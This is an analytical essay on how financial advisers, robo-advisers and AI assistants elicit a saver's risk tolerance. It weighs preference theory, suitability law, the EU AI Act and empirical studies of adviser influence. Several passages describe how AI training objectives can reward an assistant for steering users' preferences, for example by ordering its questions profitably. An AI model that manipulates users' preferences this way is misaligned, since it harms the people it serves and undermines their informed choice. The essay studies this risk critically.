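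However, bids can differ from preferences. A student whose bid was far above the price could move part of the way towards it without risking having to drink, so some of the drift may have been harmless imitation. The discovery hypothesis is also difficult to refute, since its defenders can attribute any remaining inconsistency to too little practice. Sugden (2024), in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, recalls that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman similarly complained that Plott assumed people were rational underneath whenever their behaviour didn't show it.

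The evidence allows each view to be right about some preferences. The saver may have a general dislike of large losses, which would fit the stable scores on long questionnaires, but no preference between 50% and 60% in stocks. She also gets very little of the practice that Plott's hypothesis requires, because market crashes are rare, she will retire once, and a good result may be due to luck. Even if she has a precise preference, she probably won't have discovered it by the time the assistant needs a number.

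### What asking without steering could mean

The assistant should try to disturb the saver's preference as little as possible if she already has one, but if she is still forming it, anything the assistant does will help shape it. Slovic cites an earlier proposal that people who design surveys about unfamiliar goods should think of themselves as architects building a defensible answer rather than archaeologists uncovering one. He also cites the philosopher MacLean, who argues that doctors help construct a patient's preference when they explain a treatment and ask for consent. MacLean says doctors should do this consciously and without dominating the patient, but he offers no simple rules.

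Any wording of the question will influence the saver's answer. Even if an assistant asks her both about losing $20,000 in a year and about having more money at retirement, it has to ask one first. There are at least four plausible standards for deciding which influences to accept. Suppose the loss question leads her to choose 40% in stocks and the retirement question leads her to choose 70%.

**The choice holds across framings.** In 2009, the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a way to judge what is better for people without assuming that they have a true preference. One option beats another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any framing. If the saver never goes below 40% or above 70% under any wording, the assistant can rule out everything outside that range. But the rule doesn't rank 40% against 70%, a difference of $30,000 of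 her savings. Bernheim and Rangel would let the assistant ignore a framing that made her misunderstand her options, but she understood both questions. Earlier influence can also produce agreement across framings. A woman who has heard for years that stocks are for gamblers may refuse them under every wording.

**She endorses the choice when informed.** The assistant could show the saver both answers, explain the risks and ask which answer represents her better. Kahneman defended a similar approach in emails that Sugden published. He thought people often know which of two conflicting answers belongs to their "true self", usually the one they give when calm and looking at the broader picture. For example, someone may turn down a gamble each time it comes up but accept ten of them as a package, and Kahneman believed most people would stand by their answer about the package. The saver might likewise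 decide that twenty years matter more than one bad year. Kahneman accepted that some conflicts leave people with no answer.

Sugden doubts that people's views about their true selves are so stable, and these views may well shift with the situation, as other preferences do. A more serious problem is that someone who has been thoroughly steered may endorse the result. If the assistant skilfully promoted stock funds for a year, the saver could know every relevant fact, consider both questions and sincerely say that 70% reflects her true self. She would say the same if the assistant had simply taught her well, so we can't tell from her endorsement whether she was taught or steered.

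**The preference matches what would have developed without the system.** This test would catch the year of promotion, if anyone could work out what she would have wanted otherwise. But it treats the preference she would have had as the right one, even though bad circumstances may have produced it. In the classic account, *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences that shrink to fit what a person can get adaptive preferences. The title comes from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the saver grew up in a family that never had money to invest, she may say that stocks aren't for people like her, and without the assistant she would go on saying it.

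The same standard would count against changes that people welcome. In *DimSteer*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) gave 16 writers a tool that found ways a language model's drafts could vary, such as in warmth, and turned them into sliders. The writers found the options useful, but 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes.

**She accepts the process that formed the preference.** Elster objected to sour grapes partly because the fox's preference changes without his awareness, whereas a person can also deliberately decide to want less. To apply this standard, the assistant could tell the saver that it opened with the retirement question because its maker earns more from stock funds. If she would no longer stand by 70% after hearing that, the preference fails the standard, even if every statement in the conversation was true.

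This comes closest to what is objectionable about steering, but the process can shape her judgement of it. A year of friendly conversation may have taught her to trust the assistant and not mind the disclosure. She may also dislike how she came to a preference and still want to keep it. Someone who took up investing because of a pushy advertisement, for example, may dislike the advertisement but keep investing because they enjoy it. The assistant could avoid the first difficulty by asking at the start what kinds of influence she will accept, but her answer would then override her later judgement, which may be better.

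### Which version of the person counts?

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, put this problem into mathematics. Developers commonly train AI systems to maximize a reward function, a rule that scores what happens by how much a person likes it, and they usually assume that the rule stays fixed. Carroll and colleagues let it depend on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ. The total score for a series of actions is then:

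**total = sum over all steps of R_θ(situation, action, next situation)**

R_θ is the rating a person in state θ would give that step. The same person can rate a step differently in different states, so a developer has to choose which state's ratings to use before adding them up.

A small example, built like one of theirs, shows how much depends on that decision. Each year for three years, the assistant either promotes stocks to a saver who starts out cautious or leaves her alone. While she is cautious, she rates a year of promotion at −10. One year of promotion makes her bold, and she then rates each further year of it at +10. Without promotion, she stays cautious. Whether cautious or bold, she rates being left alone at 0.

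| Whose ratings count | Three years of promotion | Leaving her alone | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hers at the time | −10 + 10 + 10 = 10 | 0 | Promote |
| Her final self's | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 0 | Promote |
| Her initial self's | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | 0 | Leave alone |
| Those of the self she would have been without the assistant | −10 − 10 − 10 = −30 | 0 | Leave alone |

The first two objectives reward the assistant for changing her. Carroll and colleagues compare the first to recommender systems that learn to maximize clicks over time. They compare the second to the standard way of training language models on human ratings, because raters judge a response after it may already have persuaded them. Using the final self's ratings is especially permissive. Even if the assistant had only one year, promotion would win by 10 to 0, because the saver would be a bold investor by the time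 she rated it.

The last two objectives, which seem safer, can also rule out influence that she would later be glad of. For example, the assistant might be teaching her how stocks work. She dreads the first year of lessons and is glad of the rest. The numbers are the same, so an assistant that follows her initial preferences will never teach her, and neither will one that follows the preferences she would have had without it. Carroll and colleagues note that, in their own examples, a different story can make the same influence look desirable without changing the mathematics.

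Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't prevent all influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life. An AI that served his initial wish would encourage him to become a poet and to remain one even though he was miserable. This objective can also lock a preference in. If the saver starts out bold and later becomes cautious through her own reading, the assistant will keep promoting stocks because her earlier self would have liked it.

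Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all, and the other four have similar trouble:

- One maximizes her ratings at the time but forbids the assistant to alter the course her preferences would have taken. In most of the examples, this leaves it with nothing to do.
- Another looks only one step ahead. This removes the reward for slow campaigns, but clickbait still pays because the user enjoys it first and loses trust later.
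- A developer can also pick one version of the person as the correct one, which assumes an answer to the original question.
- The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person that the AI could bring about would be at least as happy with the result as with no AI at all. In the saver's case, her cautious self would veto both the promotion and the lessons.

These are small, invented examples, and the failure of eight objectives doesn't prove that a ninth would fail. But the mathematics assumes that the AI knows how every version of the person would rate every action, and that "doing nothing" has a clear meaning. A real assistant would have neither advantage. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without settling which version of a friend to serve.

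Their model also leaves out people's preferences about how they change, which the fourth standard requires. Each version of the saver can rate what happens to her, but she can't directly rate the change from one version of herself to another. Someone who welcomes lessons but resents a sales pitch has a preference of this kind. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future models should let people express such preferences explicitly.

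## What must a financial adviser find out about a client, and do the rules reach AI assistants?

Financial advisers have to act without settling which version of a client counts. In the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom, the law requires them to collect certain information from each client and recommend only investments that fit it, a check called a suitability assessment. Regulators have thought quite hard about how advisers should ask for this information, but much less about whether asking changes the client. Most of their rules don't apply to general-purpose chatbots.

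### From answers to a recommendation

The main European rule is Article 25(2) of MiFID II, the 2014 directive on investment firms. An adviser must find out what the client knows about the type of product and her experience with it. The adviser must also learn her financial situation, including her ability to bear losses, and her objectives, including her risk tolerance. Under a supplementary regulation, the financial situation covers income, assets and regular commitments. Objectives cover what the money is for, how long she wants to invest it and, since August 2022, any preference for sustainable products.

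The adviser uses these answers to rule out products. A recommended product has to match the client's objectives and risk tolerance, expose her only to losses she can afford, and carry risks she knows enough to understand. It has to meet all of these conditions. If the saver has a high risk tolerance but a low risk capacity, for example, the adviser can't recommend a portfolio made up mostly of stocks. If no available product is suitable, or if the client won't give the necessary information, the adviser must not recommend anything.

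Before the trade, a retail client receives a report that explains how the advice meets her preferences and objectives. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, also expects firms to keep enough records to work out later why they recommended an investment. The records should show how the firm turned the client's answers into a risk profile, and any later change to it.

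American brokers long followed Rule 2111 of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body. It requires a broker to have good grounds to think that an investment suits at least some investors and that it suits the particular customer, and it prohibits an excessive series of trades. Since June 2020, recommendations to ordinary customers have come under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Regulation Best Interest. Both rules list nearly the same things for a broker to find out, such as the customer's age, tax status, other investments, time horizon and risk tolerance. Under the newer rule, a broker must also weigh costs and may not put the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. Firms have to keep the information they collect, but they don't have to write down their reasons for every recommendation.

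FINRA's guidance defines risk tolerance as a customer's ability and willingness to lose money in exchange for higher potential returns. This definition combines risk capacity with risk tolerance, which European law treats separately. An American firm can still ask about both, but a single "risk tolerance" box on a form doesn't show whether a client with a low score is unable or unwilling to lose money.

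Britain kept the European approach after leaving the EU, and its suitability rules are now in the FCA's handbook. It also has a lighter regime called targeted support, in which an authorised firm makes a ready-made suggestion to a group of customers with similar characteristics. The firm doesn't have to fully assess each customer.

None of these regimes sets a minimum reliability for a risk score or a minimum number of questions. European firms must ensure that their profiling tools are fit for purpose and must deal with their limitations. But a firm could follow every step and still use a short questionnaire whose random error is large enough to move the saver into a different portfolio.

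### What regulators say about the questions

ESMA's current suitability guidelines, which have applied since October 2023, contain the most detailed advice on how to question clients. ESMA tells firms to avoid misleading, vague or overly technical language, and layouts that push clients towards an answer, for example through the choice of font or spacing. Firms should also consider the order of the questions, and shouldn't combine several topics in one question when they assess knowledge or risk tolerance. This is sensible advice for a form, but a chatbot can phrase the same question differently for every client, so a supervisor would have to examine thousands of conversations to see whether the wording pushes clients towards an answer.

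ESMA also warns firms not to rely too much on clients' self-assessments. For example, a firm could ask a client how large a loss she would accept over a given period, rather than whether she feels comfortable with risk. It could also show her practical examples instead of asking whether she understands diversification.

The case for this is strongest for knowledge and finances, because a firm can check those answers against facts, which it can't do for risk tolerance. A client's statement about how large a loss she would accept is still a stated preference, and the question's emphasis on loss could make her answer more cautious. The retest evidence also gives little reason to distrust plain self-reports, which were much more reliable than lottery tasks. But ESMA's question is more specific. A loss of $20,000 in a year means the same to the client and the adviser, whereas "comfortable with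 risk" can mean almost anything.

Under ESMA's guidelines, contradictions in a client's answers are a warning sign. ESMA's examples are a client who knows little about investing but wants to take a lot of risk, and a cautious client with ambitious goals. The firm should contact such clients and resolve the contradiction. An online service can alert the client when her answers don't fit together, or flag the answers for a member of staff. The SEC's staff gave American robo-advisers similar advice in 2017, and also suggested pop-up boxes to explain difficult questions.

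The alert can influence the answer. If the saver says that she fears losses but wants high returns, an assistant can ask "Are you sure you want to be so cautious?" or "Are you sure you need such high returns?" Either question would remove the contradiction. A firm that earns more from stock funds has a reason to prefer the first.

EU law holds the investment firm responsible for the assessment even if software makes the whole recommendation.

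ESMA's clearest request for neutrality concerns how firms ask about sustainability preferences. The adviser has to explain the choices, since few clients know the legal categories, but should not influence the answer. The adviser asks about sustainability after establishing the client's other objectives, finances and knowledge. This order keeps a client's interest in green funds from overriding her need for safety. But she then answers after a long discussion of risk and return, which may make sustainability seem like an extra.

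Written standards haven't been enough in Britain. In its 2011 guidance on risk profiling, the Financial Services Authority reported that about half of the investment files it had judged unsuitable since 2008 failed because the investment didn't match the risk the customer was willing and able to take. It also found that nine of the 11 risk-profiling tools it examined had weaknesses that could lead to flawed results, such as poorly worded questions or too much weight on particular answers. The regulator was also concerned that firms failed to identify customers who shouldn't take any investment risk and should have kept their money in cash.

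### When the match is good but the profile isn't

Suppose two firms advise the saver. One asks the loss question first, records a cautious profile and recommends 40% in stocks. The other asks the retirement question first, records a bolder profile and recommends 70%. Each recommendation fits the recorded profile, and each firm can produce a correct suitability report. An inspector who compares profiles with products will find nothing wrong.

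Suitability rules mostly test whether a product fits the client's profile. They work well against an adviser who ignores what the client said, which was the older problem, but less well if the adviser can influence what the client says, because the adviser has then partly shaped the profile.

ESMA warns of one version of this, in which an adviser gets a client to update her profile so that an unsuitable product appears suitable, though nothing in her situation has changed. It suggests that firms look for profiles that change very often or just before a recommended purchase, and report them to their control staff. This check is useful and easy to automate, but it compares each recorded profile with the previous one, so it cannot detect steering that happened during the first interview.

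EU law also lets a client adapt her sustainability preferences if no available product meets them, but the firm must record her decision and her reasons. The adviser has something to gain from persuading her to adapt them, so it helps that a supervisor can examine the record. No similar duty applies when a client becomes more willing to take risks during a conversation. Extending the duty to that case would be fairly simple for an AI system that stores the whole conversation, though a steered client may give reasons she picked up from the assistant.

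Britain comes closer to regulating the influence itself. Since 2023, the FCA's Consumer Duty has required firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. Under the FCA's guidance, one example of failing to act in good faith is exploiting customers' emotions or biases to create demand for a product. That example could apply even if the product matches the customer's profile. But an FCA supervisor would have to show that the firm created the demand, which requires some evidence of what customers would otherwise have wanted.

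In July 2023, the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, covering technology that brokers and investment advisers use to predict or guide investors' behaviour. Firms would have had to check whether the technology put their interests ahead of investors' and, if so, eliminate or neutralise the effect. Telling customers about the conflict would not have been enough.

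This could have covered a system that nobody designed to steer users, such as an assistant that learned to favour the retirement question. The broker using it would have had to look for the conflict and remove its effect. But the proposal defined covered technology very broadly, and critics objected that the definition could include ordinary tools such as spreadsheets. In June 2025, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others. Regulation Best Interest and advisers' general duties to clients still apply, but no American rule requires this test.

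The EU is still changing its rules. The European Commission proposed the Retail Investment Strategy in May 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal in December 2025. The new duties for advisers don't yet bind firms, since they depend on changes to national law. The Commission's draft would have advisers ask what else a client owns. This would help them measure the client's risk capacity, but it would do little to show whether they had influenced the client's risk tolerance.

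### The European ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act restricts how AI systems may influence people, in finance and elsewhere. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

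The ban covers techniques with the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour, and under the act's recitals the company need not have intended the harm. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques during training. Because of the word "purposefully", it is still arguable whether the ban covers an assistant that came to ask questions in a profitable order without being designed to.

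The threshold of significant harm is a larger obstacle. Financial harm can count, and the Commission's guidelines tell authorities to consider its severity, duration, cumulative effect and the vulnerability of the people affected. But steering can do very little harm to each person. Suppose 50% in stocks is right for the saver under the portfolio formula, and an assistant steers her to 60%. Her loss is:

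**loss per year = savings × γ × variance / 2 × (change in share)²**

With the earlier market figures, a best share of 50% corresponds to a γ of about 3.1, so her loss is $100,000 × 3.1 × 0.0324 / 2 × 0.1², or about $50 a year. No authority would call that significant harm to her. But if the assistant did the same to a million such savers, together they would lose about $50 million a year. The ban refers to harm to groups but has no rule for adding up many small losses.

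The rule requires that she would not otherwise have made the decision. That is as hard to prove as created demand is under the Consumer Duty, because someone has to estimate what she would have done without the technique.

The table shows how the two European regimes would probably apply to cases like the saver's. Neither regime addresses these cases directly, so the answers are judgements.

| Case | Suitability rules | AI Act, Article 5 |
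|---|---|---|
| A robo-adviser recommends more stocks than her answers allow | Breach | No breach without a banned technique |
| It always asks about retirement first, and its advice fits her answers | Probably no breach | Probably no breach |
| It gets her to redo the questionnaire so that a fund will fit | Breach if her situation hasn't changed | Depends on the technique and the harm |
| It uses guilt to rush her into risking money she needs for rent | Breach | Probably a breach |

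The second case is the kind of steering an assistant could most easily learn, and neither regime deals with it well. General consumer law might do better, because EU law on unfair commercial practices also bans misleading and aggressive conduct that distorts consumers' decisions, and it doesn't require significant harm. But the order of two honest questions is hard to describe as misleading or aggressive.

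### Does a chatbot give advice?

Article 5 applies to a general-purpose assistant in the EU whether or not its maker is a financial firm, but suitability rules apply only to those who carry out a regulated activity. In the EU and the UK, regulated investment advice must concern a particular investment. "Put 60% in stocks" generally doesn't count, even from a human, while "buy this stock fund" can. American law is broader on this point, because the SEC's staff say paid advice on whether to hold securities at all may be covered.

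So the saver's original question, how much of her $100,000 to put in stocks, can fall outside the European and British definitions, even though the split between stocks and safer assets largely determines how much risk she takes. If the assistant then names a fund as suitable for her circumstances, its answer looks much more like regulated advice.

The FCA instead draws the line according to the tool's purpose. International Adviser's *Young investors placing too much trust in AI, FCA says* reports the regulator's position that general-purpose chatbots are not regulated, while tools specifically set up to give financial advice probably would be. This distinction is easy to apply to a bank's investment bot, but harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant that also remembers the saver's income, reads her account statements and recommends a fund by name.

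Gareth Fatchett, of the law firm FS Legal Solicitors, disputes the position. In *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, Fatchett (2026) describes asking a selection of widely available models for financial advice to test the claim that their users don't receive regulated advice. The regulatory perimeter is the boundary between activities that need the FCA's authorisation and those that don't.

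The critics have a good argument. British law regulates activities, so if a company's system recommends a particular fund based on the saver's circumstances, it is hard to see why its ability to do other things should matter. A person who gave such advice for a living would need authorisation even if they also taught French. But a chatbot's maker can reply that it sells a tool for producing text, that it never presented the answer as suitable for her, and that it isn't in the business of advising on investments. Fatchett accepts there are "genuine legal complications". The maker's argument will weaken as companies connect assistants to financial accounts and advertise them for managing money.

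### What the Mills Review recommended

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, then one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His report, published on 6 July 2026, drew on 140 written submissions and the survey of 5,026 adults. Mills sees a case for AI advice because only 9% of consumers use traditional advisers and about £300 billion is held in accounts that pay little interest. About 26% of people already trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for financial advice.

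He warns that extreme personalisation could match products better to people's needs but could also allow "personalised manipulation". Both uses depend on much the same information. For example, a record of the saver panicking in the last crash can help an assistant protect her from a portfolio she won't stick to, but it can also help the assistant work out which reassurance will get her to buy one.

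Mills found the framework sound overall, but worried that general-purpose tools could shape financial decisions without clear oversight. The first of his seven recommendations is to "secure and adapt the regulatory perimeter". According to Skadden's *FCA's Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services* (2026), he wanted the FCA to review the position of general-purpose models within three to six months. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* says the review could lead the FCA to amend its guidance, recommend that the government change the law, or keep its current approach.

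Mills did not call for an immediate extension of the perimeter. Skadden reports that, for the longer term, he recommended that the FCA seek stronger powers over critical suppliers to the financial system, powers under the Designated Activities Regime, and direct powers under Britain's 2024 consumer and competition act. The Designated Activities Regime seems best suited to chatbots, because it allows rules for particular activities without requiring everyone who carries them out to be authorised. The FCA could use it to set rules for advice-like conversations without regulating every AI company as an investment firm.

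Freshfields (2026) expects the regulatory perimeter and the boundary between advice and guidance to come under growing pressure as AI starts to act for consumers. Many in the industry welcomed a review of the perimeter. In International Adviser's *Industry welcomes proposed changes to regulatory perimeters in Mills Review*, Maria Fritzsche of PIMFA, a trade body for wealth managers and advisers, calls for a level playing field with regulated firms. Greg Davies of Oxford Risk argues that firms will need "auditable suitability logic" as AI moves from recommending to acting. Both have a commercial interest, since PIMFA's members compete with chatbots and Oxford Risk sells suitability software. Davies's point still seems right, because a saver whose agent has already bought a fund for her needs to be able to find out what the agent assumed about her.

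### What people think protects them

On 24 July 2026, the FCA surveyed 666 UK adults aged 18 to 40 who owned investments or were considering them, and it published the results in August. International Adviser reports that 44% wrongly believed AI-generated financial information was regulated, and 32% thought official schemes would compensate them if acting on AI advice went badly. It also reports that 38% were happy to make an investment decision based only on information from an AI.

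Respondents to the same survey were more realistic about errors, with 73% recognising that AI can give inaccurate information and 86% understanding the need to check its sources. Checking sources helps with a claim about a fund's fees, but the saver has no source to check when the assistant tells her that she is "a balanced investor".

The larger survey for the Mills Review also included a case in which someone gets advice on investment options from a general-purpose AI tool. According to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026), only 40% correctly said that the person would have no formal route to recourse. The two surveys had different respondents and questions, but both suggest that many chatbot users expect protection they don't have.

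### The FCA's response

Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, responded to the Mills Review in a speech on 19 October 2026. EconoTimes reports that the FCA is working six of the review's seven recommendations into its existing plans. Rusu asked providers of general-purpose tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" when they generate financial information or advice, but set no deadline. She accepted that AI can blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity (Grice, 2026, *FCA sounds the alarm on rise of unregulated AI financial advice*). Her answer was to make the existing boundary clear, "not simply to expand our remit" (Professional Adviser, 2026, *FCA*).

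Three days later, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, confirmed in Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) that the regulator would not push for new legislation. The government and Parliament set the regulatory perimeter, so the FCA can't change it alone, but they would take its advice seriously. The FCA has also said that it doesn't plan extra regulations for AI, because technology changes quickly and its existing rules focus on outcomes.

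This caution has some merit, because full suitability duties could lead AI companies to block questions about money, and most people don't have an adviser to ask instead. A badly written rule might also apply to a chatbot that only explains what a bond is.

Disclaimers are a weak substitute. A good one might correct the mistaken belief of the 44%, but it wouldn't make the assistant ask whether the saver can afford to lose the money, stop it from recommending a fund when it knows almost nothing about her, or show whether it had steered her. Bringing chatbots inside the regulatory perimeter would address the first two problems and give her somewhere to complain. It would help less with steering, because suitability rules don't deal well with it even at regulated firms.

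The FCA is giving regulated firms more guidance on agents that act for customers. *FCA emphasises ‘consumer transparency’ in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the regulator told firms to communicate transparently about these agents. A week later, it published examples of good and poor practice and called for clear limits on what agents may do (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*). Rusu had also promised to work with industry, other regulators and AI labs on a framework for agents' identity, authority and accountability.

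The hardest case for such a framework is an agent the saver brings from outside. Suppose it chooses an ordinary stock fund and places the order through her account with a regulated broker. A broker that only carries out a customer's order for a simple product doesn't have to assess whether the product suits the customer. If the law treats the agent's order as her own, and the agent's maker as a seller of general-purpose software, then nobody has a duty to find out how much she is willing or able to lose.

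## What do advisers and robo-advisers do with the answers?

An adviser can ask about risk tolerance and still give the answer little weight. In Canada, a client's choice of adviser explained more about her portfolio than her risk tolerance, age and finances combined. Robo-advisers are online services that use an algorithm to turn questionnaire answers into a portfolio. Each applies one rule to all its clients, but the rules differ so much that one service could tell a person to put half of her money in stocks while another could tell her to put in nine-tenths.

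### How much depends on the adviser

In *Retail Financial Advice*, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2017) studied more than 10,000 Canadian advisers and their 800,000 clients, using records from four financial firms. The records included clients' answers about their risk tolerance, investment horizon and financial knowledge. These answers made a difference, with the least risk-tolerant clients holding about 40% of their portfolios in stocks on average and the most risk-tolerant about 80%.

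Even so, clients with similar answers often had very different portfolios. To see how much of this came from the adviser, the researchers fitted a model that can be written like this:

**stock share = adviser's usual level + adjustment for the client's traits + adjustment for the year + unexplained remainder**

The adviser's usual level is the same for all of an adviser's clients, so it captures whatever their portfolios have in common after the model has allowed for their traits. Leaving out one part of the model at a time shows how much each contributes:

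| What the model includes | Variation in stock share explained |
|---|---|
| Client's traits only | 12% |
| Adviser only | 22% |
| Both | 30% |

Moving from an adviser at the 25th percentile of usual stock share to one at the 75th adds 20 percentage points to a client's stock share. For the saver, that would be $20,000 more in stocks, and the difference could depend on which adviser was available.

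Many of these advisers also invested through their own firms, so the researchers could compare advisers' portfolios with their clients'. In an earlier version of the paper, Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues (2014) report that the adviser's own stock share was by far the strongest predictor of the client's. For every extra 10 percentage points an adviser held in stocks, clients held about 2.5 points more than expected from their traits.

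Advisers can do this in good faith. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021), in *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, found that Canadian advisers typically invested their own money just as they told clients to. They traded often, chased past returns and preferred expensive funds, and their own results were about as poor as their clients'. They kept investing this way after leaving the industry, when they no longer had clients to impress. An adviser who believes that stocks are safe in the long run will sincerely recommend them to cautious and bold clients alike. The adviser is still steering clients, because the advice moves each of them toward the adviser's own taste.

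Commissions may also influence what advisers recommend. Advisers aged 60 or over put about ten percentage points more of their clients' portfolios into stocks than the youngest advisers did, and the advisers' own portfolios didn't explain the difference. Foerster and colleagues suggest this may be because stock funds pay higher commissions and advisers close to retirement worry less about their reputation.

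The 2014 version also estimates what clients would have held with no adviser. In 2001, Canada introduced registration and capital requirements for advisers outside Quebec, and the share of households with an adviser fell by about 4 percentage points compared with Quebec. The researchers calculate from this that having an adviser raised the stock share of the affected households by 30 percentage points. The exact size is uncertain because the estimate relies on a small change in adviser use and a single comparison province. Holding more stocks may well have suited many of these people, but extra fees of about 1.7% a year used up nearly all of the 1.8% in additional expected return.

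### What else could explain it?

Bold clients might choose bold advisers, so Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to change advisers because the old one had died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios moved away from what the old adviser's clients typically held and towards what the new adviser's clients held. The earlier version of the paper covered only purchases made after the change, since penalties for selling early can keep people in old funds. Its model also included a separate term for each client, which captures any lasting difference between clients, whether or not a form asks about it. These terms explained 31% of the variation, and adding the adviser raised the figure to 47%. Matching therefore can't account for most of the adviser's influence, although clients weren't assigned to new advisers at random.

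A more charitable explanation is that advisers know things about their clients that the forms don't show. If an adviser learns over several meetings that a client is more nervous than she said, he should put less of her money in stocks than her answers imply. The average self-report about risk has a reliability of 0.61. If the forms are no more reliable, and advisers respond to clients' true traits, then traits measured without error might explain about 20% of the variation instead of 12%. The 2014 paper plays down measurement error because a Swedish study based on official records explained a similarly small share. That is reassuring about errors in age and income, but not about errors in risk tolerance, which official records don't include.

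However, better knowledge of each client would make an adviser's portfolios more varied, and it wouldn't explain why those portfolios resemble the adviser's own. The comparison may also understate advisers' influence. If an adviser gets a client to describe herself as bolder on the form, the effect appears in the model as hers, not the adviser's.

Clients who bring their own ideas to an adviser don't always get better advice. *Client Involvement in Expert Advice* (Hackethal, Laudenbach and colleagues, 2018) analysed the minutes of about 17,000 meetings at a large German bank. The bank told its advisers to recommend funds from a prepared list, and ten products made up about half of the value of all recommended purchases. Only 8% of clients brought an idea of their own, such as a Jamaican bond. When they did, advisers often dropped the list and followed the client's idea, even if this led to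 a badly diversified portfolio.

These clients took more risk for no better return, though they differed from the others in ways that might explain part of the gap. They were just as satisfied as clients who took the standard funds, so the bank couldn't have found the problem by asking clients if they were happy. A client who asks for a Jamaican bond has stated a preference for a product but may not want the extra risk that comes with it.

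### From answers to a portfolio

Robo-advisers remove the influence of a human adviser's mood and personal taste. *The Big Spenddown* (Polansky, Chandler and Mottola, 2018) describes the usual process. The client answers a few questions about her goals, time horizon and risk tolerance, and an algorithm uses the answers to place her in a ready-made portfolio, usually of low-cost exchange-traded funds. Most services consider only the account they manage, so the algorithm may not account for a large pension the client also has invested in stocks.

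Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, show the steps in detail at a leading Chinese robo-adviser. Clients answer 11 questions, each answer earns points, and the total puts the client in one of five categories:

| Category | Total score |
|---|---|
| C1, most cautious | 18–19 |
| C2 | 20–28 |
| C3 | 29–38 |
| C4 | 39–68 |
| C5, boldest | 69–89 |

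Clients who score 40 and 68 are in the same category, but a client who scores 69 is in a higher one. This boundary matters because the average score in the researchers' sample was 67. A C5 client's report calls her "Aggressive", which is also the name of the service's riskiest strategy. That strategy has 47% in stocks, compared with 24% for the safest. A C4 client who tries to open an account for the Aggressive strategy gets a warning, and she can't buy the riskiest products unless she retakes the questionnaire and scores higher.

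Anyone who says she prefers a 4% return with no possible loss goes into C1, whatever else she answers. This rule is a sensible safeguard for someone who really can't accept losses, but it also means that misreading one question can decide the result.

In other questionnaires, some answers make no difference. In 2016, Tertilt and Scholz tested 13 German, British and American robo-advisers by entering many combinations of answers and recording the resulting portfolios. As Ross (2019) explains in *To Advise, or Not to Advise*, some services asked questions that had no effect on the client's risk assessment. A firm may have other reasons to ask them, including legal ones, but a client can't tell which answers count.

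Ross also reports that most of the questionnaires fell short of the usual standard on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well the answers to a test agree with one another. This is weaker evidence against them than it sounds, because questions about age, income and fear of losses are meant to cover different things, and a young client need not be rich or unafraid of losses. But the low scores do mean that errors in the answers can't be relied on to cancel out, as they can in a long test of risk tolerance.

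Scherer and Lehner (2022) collected about 243,000 combinations of client details and recommended portfolios from 16 German robo-advisers, which held about 78% of the assets in that market. They found little individual tailoring. The services largely ignored clients' future wages and how closely those wages follow the stock market, both of which matter in modern portfolio theory. A civil servant and a stockbroker with the same savings would probably get similar advice, even though the stockbroker could also lose his job in a crash.

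### One client on many platforms

Different services may recommend different portfolios for the same client, even though each service's algorithm gives identical clients the same one. Cerulli Associates, a research firm, compared what seven services recommended for an imaginary 27-year-old saving for retirement. Hedge Fund Alpha's *FINRA's Report On Digital Investment Advice*, which reprints part of the regulator's 2016 report, says the recommended share of stocks ranged from 51% to 90%. With the market figures used earlier, those shares correspond to γ values of 3.0 and 1.7. The services may have disagreed about markets rather than about the client, but the difference in her risk would be the same.

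A larger comparison in 2019 covered 53 robo-advisers in the United States and Germany. Researchers invented three 48-year-old men with the same income, all saving for retirement with a horizon of three to five years, and entered their details on every platform. The men differed mainly in their attitude to risk:

| Invented investor | Average share in stocks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 35% | 0% | 100% |
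| Moderate | 56% | 14% | 100% |
| Bold | 73% | 18% | 100% |

The averages are in the right order, so the questionnaires pick up something about risk tolerance. But at least one platform would have put all of a cautious man's money into stocks even though he had a short investment horizon, which is hard to defend under any theory.

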